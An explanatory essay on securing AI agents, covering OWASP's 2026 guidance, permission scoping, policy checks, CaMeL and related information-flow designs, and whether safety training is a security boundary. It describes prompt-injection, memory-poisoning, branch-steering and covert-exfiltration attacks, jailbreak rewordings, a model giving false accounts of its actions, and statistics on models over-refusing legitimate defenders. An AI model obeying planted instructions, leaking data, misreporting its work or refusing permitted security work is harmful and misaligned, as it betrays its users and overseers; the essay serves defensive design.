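A company can build its AI system on the assumption that the model will do anything its inputs can make it do. The designers work out what an attacker could do with the model's tools, then use ordinary software, and sometimes people, to limit the damage. These controls still work after a jailbreak because they don't depend on the model behaving as intended.

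Suppose a company has an accounts assistant that reads suppliers' emails, checks invoices against orders and makes payments. An outsider could email it an invoice containing hidden instructions, and a dishonest employee could jailbreak it directly. The company can limit what either achieves, but each control leaves some attacks possible.

### What OWASP recommends

OWASP published its 2026 Top 10 for LLM Applications in August. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, its main advice on prompt injection is to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and then restrict what the model may do and what its outputs can reach. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, says in the announcement from OWASP (2026) that security must assume AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled".

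The list's third-ranked risk, up from sixth, is excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, reports four measures that Wilson recommends against it:

- read-only tools instead of general-purpose connectors
- requests made under the user's own limited identity
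- a policy check between the model and any system it can affect
- human approval for actions that are hard to reverse

Wilson works for a security company, Exabeam, but none of these measures requires its products.

Votes by practitioners determined about three-quarters of OWASP's ranking, and 6,639 recorded incidents determined the rest. Prompt injection came first, although it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP argues that companies work hard to stop injections, so fewer successful ones reach public databases. That may be right, but the attacks could also be rare, or victims could be failing to notice them. The case for limiting agents is better supported. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity said in OWASP's announcement that expert judgement and the incident record agreed most clearly on excessive agency.

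NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a Japanese commentary, notes that OWASP added little to its entry on excessive agency and concludes that known risks have now appeared in practice. But OWASP expanded its entry on prompt injection. The commentary quotes a new example in which text planted in a support ticket or feedback form "makes the user's LLM act under its own elevated credentials".

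### Permissions and credentials

If the accounts assistant searches for orders with the employee's own permissions, as version B of the HR assistant does, a jailbreak exposes no files that the employee couldn't already open. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* lists checking access before retrieval among OWASP's recommendations. A planted instruction can still make the assistant use the employee's own access, as in OWASP's support-ticket example.

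A company can reduce a jailbroken model's access by giving each tool a narrow credential. The database or payment system checks the credential on every request and rejects anything outside its scope. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives the example of a tool that only needs to read a database but logs in with an account that can also change and delete records. If the tool used a read-only account, the database would reject a deletion even if an attacker fully controlled the model.

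The accounts assistant could use a read-only account to match invoices. Its payment tool could have a credential that expires after an hour and allows payments only to registered suppliers, of up to £5,000 each. The software that runs the tools should hold these credentials and keep them out of the model's input, since a jailbroken model can reveal any password it was given. An attacker can still do anything the credentials allow, such as paying a registered supplier £4,900 for goods that never arrived.

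Narrow credentials also help when nobody is attacking. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) cites a study in which leading models used only the authority they needed throughout the task on fewer than 15% of requests. One cause was that powerful tools often needed fewer details. For example, a tool that searches one folder requires the folder's name, but one that searches the whole account may require no input. Telling the model to prefer the narrow tool may help, but the company can solve the problem by removing the broad one.

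### A policy check before each action

The company can also put a policy check between the model and its tools. When the model requests an action, such as a payment, conventional software compares the request with a set of rules before the tool runs. OWASP advises developers to check every request this way and never to let the model decide whether an action is allowed.

Li and Zhao express the central rule as

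$$\mathrm{auth}(a) \subseteq A$$

where $\mathrm{auth}(a)$ is the authority that action $a$ uses and $A$ is the authority that the user has granted. If an employee asks the assistant to pay one invoice, $A$ might cover a single payment to that supplier for the amount on the order. The software can allow an action that falls within $A$, narrow one that goes too far, or refer it to a person. Li and Zhao also want it to check whether the instruction came from the user or from untrusted content.

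They argue that safety training can't replace this check because the text a model reads doesn't contain the user's authorization. In an experiment they describe, an agent encountered planted instructions to delete a user's account as part of a supposed product test. The original model refused, but a version trained to resist injections deleted the account in 78% of such attacks, apparently because it had learned to react to suspicious wording and this request had none.

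The experiment shows why agents should be tested on what they do as well as on what they refuse. But Li and Zhao go too far in concluding that training can't make actions safe. A developer can describe the user's authority in the model's input and label untrusted text, and a model could learn to respect both most of the time. An attacker may still find wording that makes the model ignore them, but no wording changes the result when software compares an account number with a list.

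Somebody still has to define $A$, which is easy for "pay this invoice" and much harder for "sort out the problem with this supplier". Rules that are too broad let attacks through, and rules that are too narrow stop the assistant from doing its job. Li and Zhao list this among the open problems, along with deciding how much authority an agent should pass on when it delegates to other agents.

Attackers can also combine actions that each satisfy the rules. Ten payments of £4,900 would each pass a £5,000 limit. The survey by Mia and colleagues includes STAC, an attack that builds harmful operations from sequences of tool calls. The software can keep a running total of payments, but its designers have to anticipate each kind of combination. OWASP has taken on an Agent Control Standard, which should help companies enforce rules while an agent is running, but companies still have to work out which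 rules they need.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

When a model reads a supplier's email before deciding what to do next, the supplier can influence that decision. In 2023 Willison proposed splitting the work between two models. A privileged model plans the task and can use tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model with no tools reads that text instead.

This stops planted text from adding a step to the plan, but the text can still corrupt the information the steps use. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Their system, CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), developed at Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and elsewhere, tracks where each piece of information came from and who may receive it.

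In one of their examples, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the name of the document. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. The privileged model reads the request and descriptions of the available tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python to find the notes, extract the address and document name, fetch the document and send it.
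2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program one line at a time.
3. When the program needs something from the notes, the interpreter passes them to the quarantined model. That model must return the requested type of information, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and permitted readers.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy.

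These labels are the "capabilities" in CaMeL's name. They carry over when the program combines information. If it computes a value $v$ from $v_1, \dots, v_n$, then in simplified form

$$\mathrm{sources}(v) = \bigcup_i \mathrm{sources}(v_i), \qquad \mathrm{readers}(v) = \bigcap_i \mathrm{readers}(v_i)$$

For example, if Alice and Bob may read one document while Alice and Carol may read another, only Alice may read a summary of both.

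An attacker could edit the meeting notes so that the quarantined model returns the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The program would not change, and it would still try to send one document to one address. But the address would come from the notes, not from the user, and the attacker would not be one of the document's permitted readers. A policy that requires the address to come from the user or the recipient to be a permitted reader would block the email or ask the user to confirm it.

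CaMeL doesn't need either model to recognise the attack. A jailbroken quarantined model can return false information, but it can't call a tool or remove a label. This guarantee depends on the interpreter, labels and policies being correct, and engineers can inspect all three.

### Results on AgentDojo

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks that some of the same researchers had helped publish in 2024. The original version has 97 tasks, such as managing email, making bank payments and booking travel, and 629 security tests that combine tasks with planted instructions.

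CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for a system with no defence. The other 23% were tasks it failed to complete, not attacks that succeeded. CaMeL also used a median of about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens, which makes it slower and more expensive.

Better engineering could recover some of the lost tasks. The privileged model sometimes wrote a program that failed because a tool's documentation didn't describe what the tool would return. Other failures follow from the design. If a user asks an assistant to do the tasks listed in an email, the privileged model can't plan them without reading the email, which would let the sender influence the plan.

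AgentDojo's tasks are simpler than many real jobs, and an agent that investigates a software fault over several hours can't plan every step in advance. The loss on such jobs may therefore be larger than the seven points measured on AgentDojo. For work such as paying invoices, where the steps are much the same every time, the loss could be smaller.

Companies have to decide whether the guarantee is worth this drawback when newer models already resist most injections. A company could reasonably accept the remaining risk for an assistant that drafts replies for staff to edit, but that risk is much harder to justify for one that pays invoices from strangers. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed 12 defences, which is another reason to value a guarantee that doesn't depend on which attacks the developer has tested.

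### What CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL trusts the user's request. In *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), Tallam and Miller point out that this assumption can fail and propose screening requests before the privileged model reads them. A user might paste a stranger's text into a request or be the attacker. An employee who jailbreaks the privileged model can make it write any program the interpreter accepts. The policies and the employee's permissions still limit what that program can do, so a company needs those as well.

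Information can also leak through the program's behaviour. If a program loads an image from an outside website once for every unpaid invoice, the website's owner can learn how many invoices are unpaid by counting the requests, even though no message contains the number. Debenedetti and colleagues describe this problem and offer a stricter mode, in which any action inside a loop or conditional step inherits the labels of the information that controls that loop or step. This closes some leaks but also blocks more legitimate actions.

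*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), by Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, presents Fides, a system meant to make this approach more flexible. Fides also labels information and enforces policies with conventional software, but its planning model can revise the plan as results arrive. Fides hides untrusted results from that model by default. If the model has to read one, Fides treats the model's later actions as influenced by untrusted text, and the policies can block the risky ones. This design lets an agent do more kinds of work, but the agent may lose access to its most powerful tools partway through a task.

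*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes the whole plan, including alternatives for different situations, before the agent looks at the screen. On the OSWorld test, the system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models, and the loss was much larger than on AgentDojo.

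They also found an attack they call branch steering. A hostile web page can't add a step to the plan, but it can display a fake button or message that makes the agent take the wrong branch of the plan. If a plan says "if the site asks for confirmation, click Accept", the attacker only has to display a request for confirmation. Fixing a plan in advance therefore gives little protection if the plan contains a harmful option and untrusted content determines whether the agent takes it.

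### Limits on where data can go

A company can use a firewall or similar software to block its assistant from connecting to any outside address that isn't on an approved list. This limits the damage even after a planted instruction has made the model collect confidential files. OWASP recommends running LLM applications in a sandbox, an isolated environment, partly so that an attacker can't send data to an outside server.

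Attackers can get around limits on where data can be sent by using an approved destination. The EchoLeak attack sent data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot through a Microsoft Teams address that the product's rules allowed. An assistant that is allowed to send email can also leak data without making any unusual connection, so the email tool needs its own check on recipients.

A hijacked assistant can leak data through choices that look harmless, such as which approved page to visit. If the attacker can read a website's visitor records and the assistant may visit any of its $N$ pages, each visit reveals up to $\log_2 N$ bits. With 256 pages, that is 8 bits per visit, so the assistant could reveal a 16-digit card number, which contains about 53 bits, in seven visits. Designers can reduce this leak by allowing fewer destinations or by keeping confidential data out of the part of the system that contacts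 outside websites.

### Logs and rate limits

OWASP classes logging and rate limits as measures that can reduce the damage from excessive agency but won't prevent it. Staff can use logs to see what happened and step in to limit the harm. If the accounts assistant can make at most ten payments a day of up to £5,000 each, an attacker can steal no more than £50,000 before the next morning's review.

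The tools should write the log, because a jailbroken model may give a false account of what it did. For each action, the log should record the exact arguments, the user's identity and the content the model had read beforehand. Without that content, a payment caused by a planted instruction looks the same in the log as one the user requested.

The log also has to cover the agent's long-term memory. Mia and colleagues describe an attack called MINJA, in which an attacker plants text that the agent stores in one session and retrieves in a later one. Investigators who look only at the later session, where the damage occurs, would miss the original attack.

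### Human approval

OWASP recommends human approval for sensitive actions that are hard to reverse. The tool itself should require it. In OWASP's example, an application that writes social media posts has the approval step inside the function that publishes them, so the model can't skip it.

The person approving a payment also needs reliable information, because a jailbroken accounts assistant could describe a fraudulent payment as a routine refund. The payment tool should therefore show the payee, account number and amount directly from the proposed payment, and flag anything unusual, such as a bank account the supplier has never used before.

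People who approve hundreds of legitimate requests may stop reading them. If the assistant makes 100 payments a day and one a month is fraudulent, the reviewer sees about 2,000 payments for each fraudulent one. If the company asks for approval only when a payee or bank account is new, say, three times a day, the reviewer sees about 60 a month and has time to phone the supplier on a number already on file. However, nobody then reviews fraudulent payments to existing accounts.

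Users often click through browser security warnings, but the design of a warning probably affects how often they do. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt found that users clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only 33% of Firefox's. The browsers' users may have differed, but Firefox also required more steps to continue. Accounts staff aren't casual web users, and their employer can train them and check their decisions. Even so, a company shouldn't assume that an approval means somebody has examined the request.

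Firm limits can reduce the number of permission requests. Anthropic reported in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) that its coding agent asked staff for permission 84% less often when it ran inside a sandbox that restricted its access to files and the network. The agent could work freely within those limits because mistakes there would do less harm. CaMeL, however, can add requests, since users may have to approve actions that its policies block, and Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge the risk of user fatigue.

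### Permitted actions that are still wrong

An action can come from the right user, satisfy every rule and still be a mistake. Suppose a criminal takes over a real supplier's mailbox and sends an invoice for 500 items when the supplier delivered 50. An employee has asked the assistant to process the week's invoices, the amount is below the limit, and the payment goes to the supplier's usual account. The assistant has overpaid the supplier, and the criminal can ask the company to "refund" the difference to another account.

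Li and Zhao's definition of a safe action helps explain why software misses this. It requires an action to accomplish what the user intended, stay within the user's authority and be free of an attacker's control. Software can check authority against a written rule, and it can trace the source of an instruction if the system keeps accurate labels. But it has no complete record of what the user intended. The employee wanted to pay correct invoices but never said what would make one incorrect.

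CaMeL has the same limitation when a harmful message changes only the content of an answer. If a supplier's brochure causes the quarantined model to describe a poor product as the best available, the user receives a misleading comparison even though every step followed the plan. No policy on tools or data would block it, because the user asked for a comparison.

Incorrect model outputs can trigger actions even without an attacker. OWASP moved misinformation from ninth to seventh place in its 2026 list, and Cyber Security News reports that the incident records included confident but incorrect AI outputs that had set off automated business processes. Restricting a payment tool limits both mistaken and malicious payments, but it doesn't show staff which payments are correct.

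Companies can catch some of these errors by comparing the model's action with evidence the model didn't produce. Accountants have long matched invoices against the order and the delivery record before paying. If warehouse staff recorded 50 items, conventional software can reject an invoice for 500, whatever the supplier's email says. Where no such record exists, the company can delay the payment for a day so staff have time to cancel it, or leave the decision to someone who knows the supplier.

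## Is safety alignment a security boundary?

The argument that safety alignment is not a security boundary runs as follows:

1. A security boundary has to hold against inputs that an attacker chooses, and its owner has to treat every crossing as a defect to fix.
2. Safety training gives a model a tendency to refuse, and the strength of that tendency depends on the input.
3. Attackers will keep finding inputs that the model doesn't refuse, and developers can't fix them all.
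4. Safety alignment is therefore not a security boundary.

The first premise restates the definition of a boundary, and the second describes what methods such as RLHF do. The third is a prediction that better methods could prove wrong. The impossibility theorems support it only under particular assumptions, but Anthropic and OpenAI accept it for now.

*Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (Metere, 2026) states the conclusion in almost the same words, though it calls safety training a useful heuristic. Metere also develops a rival to the agent software he criticises. Professional security testers tend to agree. The consultancy NCC Group reports in *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles* that many organisations confuse jailbreak filters with secure design. Brauchler, who works for NCC Group, objects in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough* (2025) to developers treating guardrails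 as a "first-order security control". NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that social engineering and gradual manipulation routinely defeat restrictions written into prompts.

Li and Zhao make the most developed version of the argument as it applies to agents. They think refusal suits harmful text, because the harm is in the text itself. But a command to delete user 7731 may be routine or disastrous, depending on who asked for it and what that person could authorise. They call it a "category error" to handle such commands with refusal training. They also criticise the usual safety scores, which record only whether the model correctly refused or complied. An agent gets the same score whether it searches one folder or a whole account for the same task.

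Even if developers describe a user's authority in the model's input, somebody else has to make sure the description is true.

### A model can't check who is asking

A penetration tester and an attacker can send a model the same words. The tester has permission from the system's owner, but nothing in the conversation proves it. Training the model to refuse fewer of these requests will therefore help more impostors, while training it to refuse more will also block authorised defenders.

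The attackers in Talos's logs exploited trusting models, usually by just claiming permission.

The rest of a prompt's wording also affects whether a model refuses. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal et al., 2026) describes a request to collect passwords from cloud storage and erase the logs. Three leading models refused the request when it had one introduction and complied when it had another. Similarly, in the episode that took Fable 5 offline, the model refused to review some code for security issues but agreed to "fix this code", according to Moussouris (quoted in Willison, 2026). Amazon's researchers then turned the output into scripts that tested the fixes.

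Models may be more likely to refuse defenders who mention authorisation. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts from an American competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of these legitimate requests, counting vague answers as refusals. They refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of the others.

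When the researchers removed the mentions of authorisation, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that drop could be chance, because a model that refuses a prompt once may answer it the next time. The study's most dramatic figure is a 50% refusal rate for prompts that combined attack vocabulary with a claim of authorisation, but the other published rates imply that it rests on only about ten prompts.

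Campbell and colleagues call the pattern a paradox, but a suspicious model may be reasoning correctly. By Bayes' rule, a claim of authorisation changes the odds that the sender is an attacker like this:

$$\frac{P(\text{attacker} \mid \text{claim})}{P(\text{defender} \mid \text{claim})} = \frac{P(\text{attacker})}{P(\text{defender})} \times \frac{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{attacker})}{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{defender})}$$

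If attackers claim authorisation more often than defenders do, the claim is evidence of an attack. The published rates imply that only about 6% of the students' prompts mentioned authorisation. Suppose that half of all attackers mention it and that one request in 100 comes from an attacker. A claim then raises the probability of an attack from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 13. But if the model refused everyone who made the claim, about 12 of every 13 people it refused would be defenders. Better training can't separate the two groups when their words are identical.

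Providers can check identities outside the model instead. OpenAI vets security staff for its Trusted Access for Cyber programme and then relaxes its classifiers for them. Linder and colleagues suggest several tiers of access, from basic registration to full identity checks. These checks help, but criminals can steal verified accounts, and a verified identity doesn't prove that the owner of a particular system has agreed to a test.

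### What refusals cost defenders

In July 2026, Hugging Face was investigating a break-in by an AI agent and wanted models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the providers' safeguards blocked the work because the log contained real attack commands, and that those safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

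The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which it ran on its own machines. The analysis took hours, and the company says it would usually take days. It advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident, but adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

In *The safety penalty*, an essay for Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) defines the penalty as the friction that arises when guardrails built to protect the public obstruct legitimate security work. He thinks defenders used to accept this because the leading commercial models were far better than the alternatives, but that open-weight models have now closed most of the gap in reasoning while the guardrails on commercial models have tightened. He wants security teams to track how often their models refuse and to have a fallback.

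That is good advice, but Bianco goes too far in saying that attackers face none of this penalty. His colleagues' logs show attackers arguing with commercial models, splitting up tasks and switching models after refusals. Defenders can also download the models he says attackers use, so they are at a disadvantage mainly if they haven't prepared or their employer doesn't allow those models.

*Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, May 2026) shows how hard it is to measure the penalty. The experiment compared four open-weight models with versions that third parties had modified to refuse less. Each version ran as an agent in isolated test environments and attempted 30 security tasks five times each. The tasks included finding a planted flaw and checking that a patch worked.

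| Model | Successes, original version | Successes, version that refuses less |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1 of 150 | 21 of 150 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0 of 150 | 16 of 150 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 8 of 150 | 3 of 150 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 of 150 | 0 of 150 |

The Gemma results don't clearly show that safety training hurts defenders. The larger Gemma model never refused in any run, and the modified Gemma models also did much better on ordinary coding tasks, so the modifications had probably changed more than refusals. The modified Llama model mostly failed because it couldn't use the tools properly. David and Gervais had decided not to attribute the gap to safety training if a similar one appeared on ordinary coding, and they kept to that. They conclude that production systems still need alignment, alongside sandboxing and policy checks.

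The evidence that refusals obstruct defenders is therefore good for particular requests and incidents, but weak for agents' overall performance.

### Don't all boundaries have bugs?

Attackers have broken through every important kind of software boundary, so a successful jailbreak can't by itself disqualify alignment as one. Anthropic makes a similar comparison in a footnote to its announcement of Fable 5's return, saying that no software is immune to vulnerabilities either, but that these are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

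That difference answers the objection. Microsoft fixed all nine of the ways around Windows Administrator protection that Project Zero reported. Its engineers could say exactly what a program without administrator rights must not do, then change the code that had let it happen. Anthropic couldn't simply forbid the request used in the technique Amazon reported for Fable 5, because programmers ask models to fix code every day. It had to train a classifier that also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

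The objection does show that the third premise needs both halves. Expected bypasses disqualify a boundary only if its owner also can't reliably fix them as they come up.

A developer could eventually meet that standard for a narrow and precisely defined behaviour. Anthropic already plans to monitor, around the clock, the channels where people report important jailbreaks. If a company promised to fix every bypass of a specific restriction, and kept that promise for years, it could reasonably call the restriction a boundary. The label alone means little, since the 0DIN bug bounty lists its *Guardrail Jailbreak* category under the heading "Security boundary" but rates it as low severity.

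### Fraud detection is probabilistic too

Banks rely on software that estimates how likely a payment is to be fraudulent. The software is useful even though it misses some frauds and blocks some honest customers, and a model's refusals should arguably be held to the same standard.

Fraud detection works well partly because a bank cares about its total losses. Suppose criminals attempt 10,000 fraudulent payments of £100 each. A system that stops 95% of them saves £950,000, and the bank can absorb the remaining £50,000. Now suppose an employee wants one salary file, and an assistant refuses 95% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the employee has a 99.4% chance of getting the file within 100 tries, and the company can't undo the disclosure.

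Banks use logins and account records, not fraud detection, to decide who owns an account. They also limit payments and can sometimes recover stolen money. A company that puts similar controls around its assistant can treat refusals much as a bank treats fraud scores, as an additional check.

Brauchler (2025) compares guardrails to web application firewalls, which inspect traffic to a website for signs of attack. He says companies often made these firewalls their only defence, and the sites behind them remained vulnerable. This is a reason not to rely on a filter alone, but it isn't a reason to go without one. The fraud objection therefore justifies using refusals as a security control, but it doesn't show that they are a security boundary.

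### Some harm is within the permissions

Suppose an HR director who is authorised to read every staff file asks the company's assistant which employees are probably pregnant, so that the company can make them redundant first. The search system would allow access to every file, so only the model's refusal could keep the director from getting the list.

Careful engineering doesn't remove this problem. Metere's software compares an agent's changes with a tamper-evident log of what the agent was supposed to do, and it caught every mismatch in his tests. But he excludes theft that only involves reading data and leaves checking the meaning of a request to future work, so the director's request would pass.

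Li and Zhao's account-deletion example also supports the objection, because the original model's judgement protected the user. They suggest checks outside the model are a reason to remove defences inside it. A company that removed those defences would lose protection against requests that its rules allow but a sensible employee would question.

However, the model's judgement isn't reliable just because it is the only protection. The director could ask about medical appointments and changes in leave instead, and draw the conclusion without the model's help. The company would do better to ask whether the director needs unlimited searches of those files, and to have someone else review how the director uses them. The objection is a reason to keep training models to refuse, and to identify the places where nothing else would stop the harm.

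### Dangerous knowledge has no permission system behind it

A company can block an assistant's access to salary files, but a model's knowledge of dangerous biology is stored in its weights. Once the model has given someone a useful answer, it is too late for the provider to check that person's permissions. The advice to enforce security outside the model may therefore seem impossible for the provider to follow.

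Li and Zhao largely accept this objection. Their criticism concerns actions, and they keep refusal for harmful text. Providers also have few alternatives. Anthropic says it would have had to delay general access to Fable 5 by weeks or months if it hadn't launched the model with a very broad biology classifier.

Refusals and classifiers are indispensable here, but that doesn't make them a security boundary. The provider can enforce a stronger separation earlier by restricting who may use the model, and it can also try to keep dangerous material out of the training data. Both measures deny the knowledge to researchers with good reasons for wanting it, and neither protects against an approved user who turns out to be malicious.

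Li and Zhao draw too sharp a line between text and actions, though. They write that the same disinformation is equally harmful whoever asked for it. That may be true of disinformation, but exploit code can help a security tester fix a vulnerability or help a criminal break in. Checking authorisation for dual-use text is as difficult for the provider as checking it for actions is for a company.

### Can layers make attacks too expensive?

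Encryption works by making attacks too expensive, and Anthropic has a similar aim for Fable 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company said it wanted non-universal jailbreaks to be narrow and universal ones to be very expensive to produce, with monitoring to catch any that worked. If that succeeds, it may not matter to a potential victim whether the result is called a security boundary.

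This is the best objection, because security always depends on attackers' resources. It also applies to the whole system, including account checks and monitoring, while the original argument concerns only alignment. A company with little worth stealing could reasonably decide that such a system is enough.

But an attacker can spread the cost of a jailbreak across many victims. Suppose a universal jailbreak costs $100,000 to find and earns $5,000 from each victim. The attacker breaks even after 20 victims, so the provider has to detect and block the jailbreak before then. The attacker can also sell it. Jailbreaks also have no long record of staying expensive to find, as encryption has of staying expensive to break, and their cost can fall as soon as someone automates the search.

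Layers also protect only when they are switched on. The agent that broke into Hugging Face was running OpenAI models in an internal test, and Bianco says that OpenAI had deliberately removed the guardrails for the test. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that its production guardrails would have identified the activity as unsafe. If so, that is evidence that the layers are useful, but they couldn't protect Hugging Face from a system that ran without them.

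### Is safety training a security control at all?

NIST defines security controls as safeguards or countermeasures prescribed for an information system or organisation to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system and its information. The definition doesn't require a control to work every time, so failures alone don't prove the stronger claim that safety training isn't even a security control.

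The definition requires somebody to prescribe the control for a security purpose. A company that merely hopes its HR assistant will refuse to reveal salaries hasn't done that. If the company chooses a model because it resists such requests, tests that resistance and makes it a requirement, safety training becomes one of the company's confidentiality controls. Refusing to write abusive jokes doesn't protect information, so it counts as a safety measure but not a security control.

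Li and Zhao come closest to supporting the stronger claim, because they argue that safety training can make an agent less secure. In research they cite, models trained to resist injections failed at the first step of 47 to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% before that training. A control that stops a system from doing its job reduces its availability, which NIST's definition also covers.

However, these results show that some training methods are bad controls, which doesn't rule out training as a control. Other methods have done better. For example, OpenAI reported a large fall in successful prompt injections between two of its recent models.

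The stronger claim therefore fails. In Microsoft's terms, safety training is closest to a defence-in-depth feature.

### Attacks from outside and inside

When criminals use a provider's model against another organisation, the provider can control access to the model. It can't enforce a strict boundary between an approved user and a harmful answer, so it must keep improving refusals and classifiers even though it expects them to fail sometimes. For the provider, saying that alignment isn't a security boundary is mainly a reason to add identity checks and monitoring, and sometimes to delay a release.

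The victim can't choose, test or observe the refusals of an attacker's model, so it can't count them among its own controls under NIST's definition. It should plan its defences as if the model will comply.

A company has far more options with its own assistant because it also controls the files and tools the assistant uses. Once ordinary software enforces the rules the company can write precisely, the model's judgement matters mainly when people with permission misuse their access, or when attackers use hostile text to exploit that access. The company can decide for each case whether it could tolerate a failure.

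Over-refusal also affects different people on the two routes. When a provider tightens its safeguards to protect strangers, many of the people wrongly refused are its own customers, including security teams responding to an incident. A company that tightens its own assistant mostly inconveniences its staff. Once the payroll system enforces its own access rules, the company can let the assistant answer more freely about pay, because a mistaken answer can no longer reveal a file the employee isn't allowed to open.
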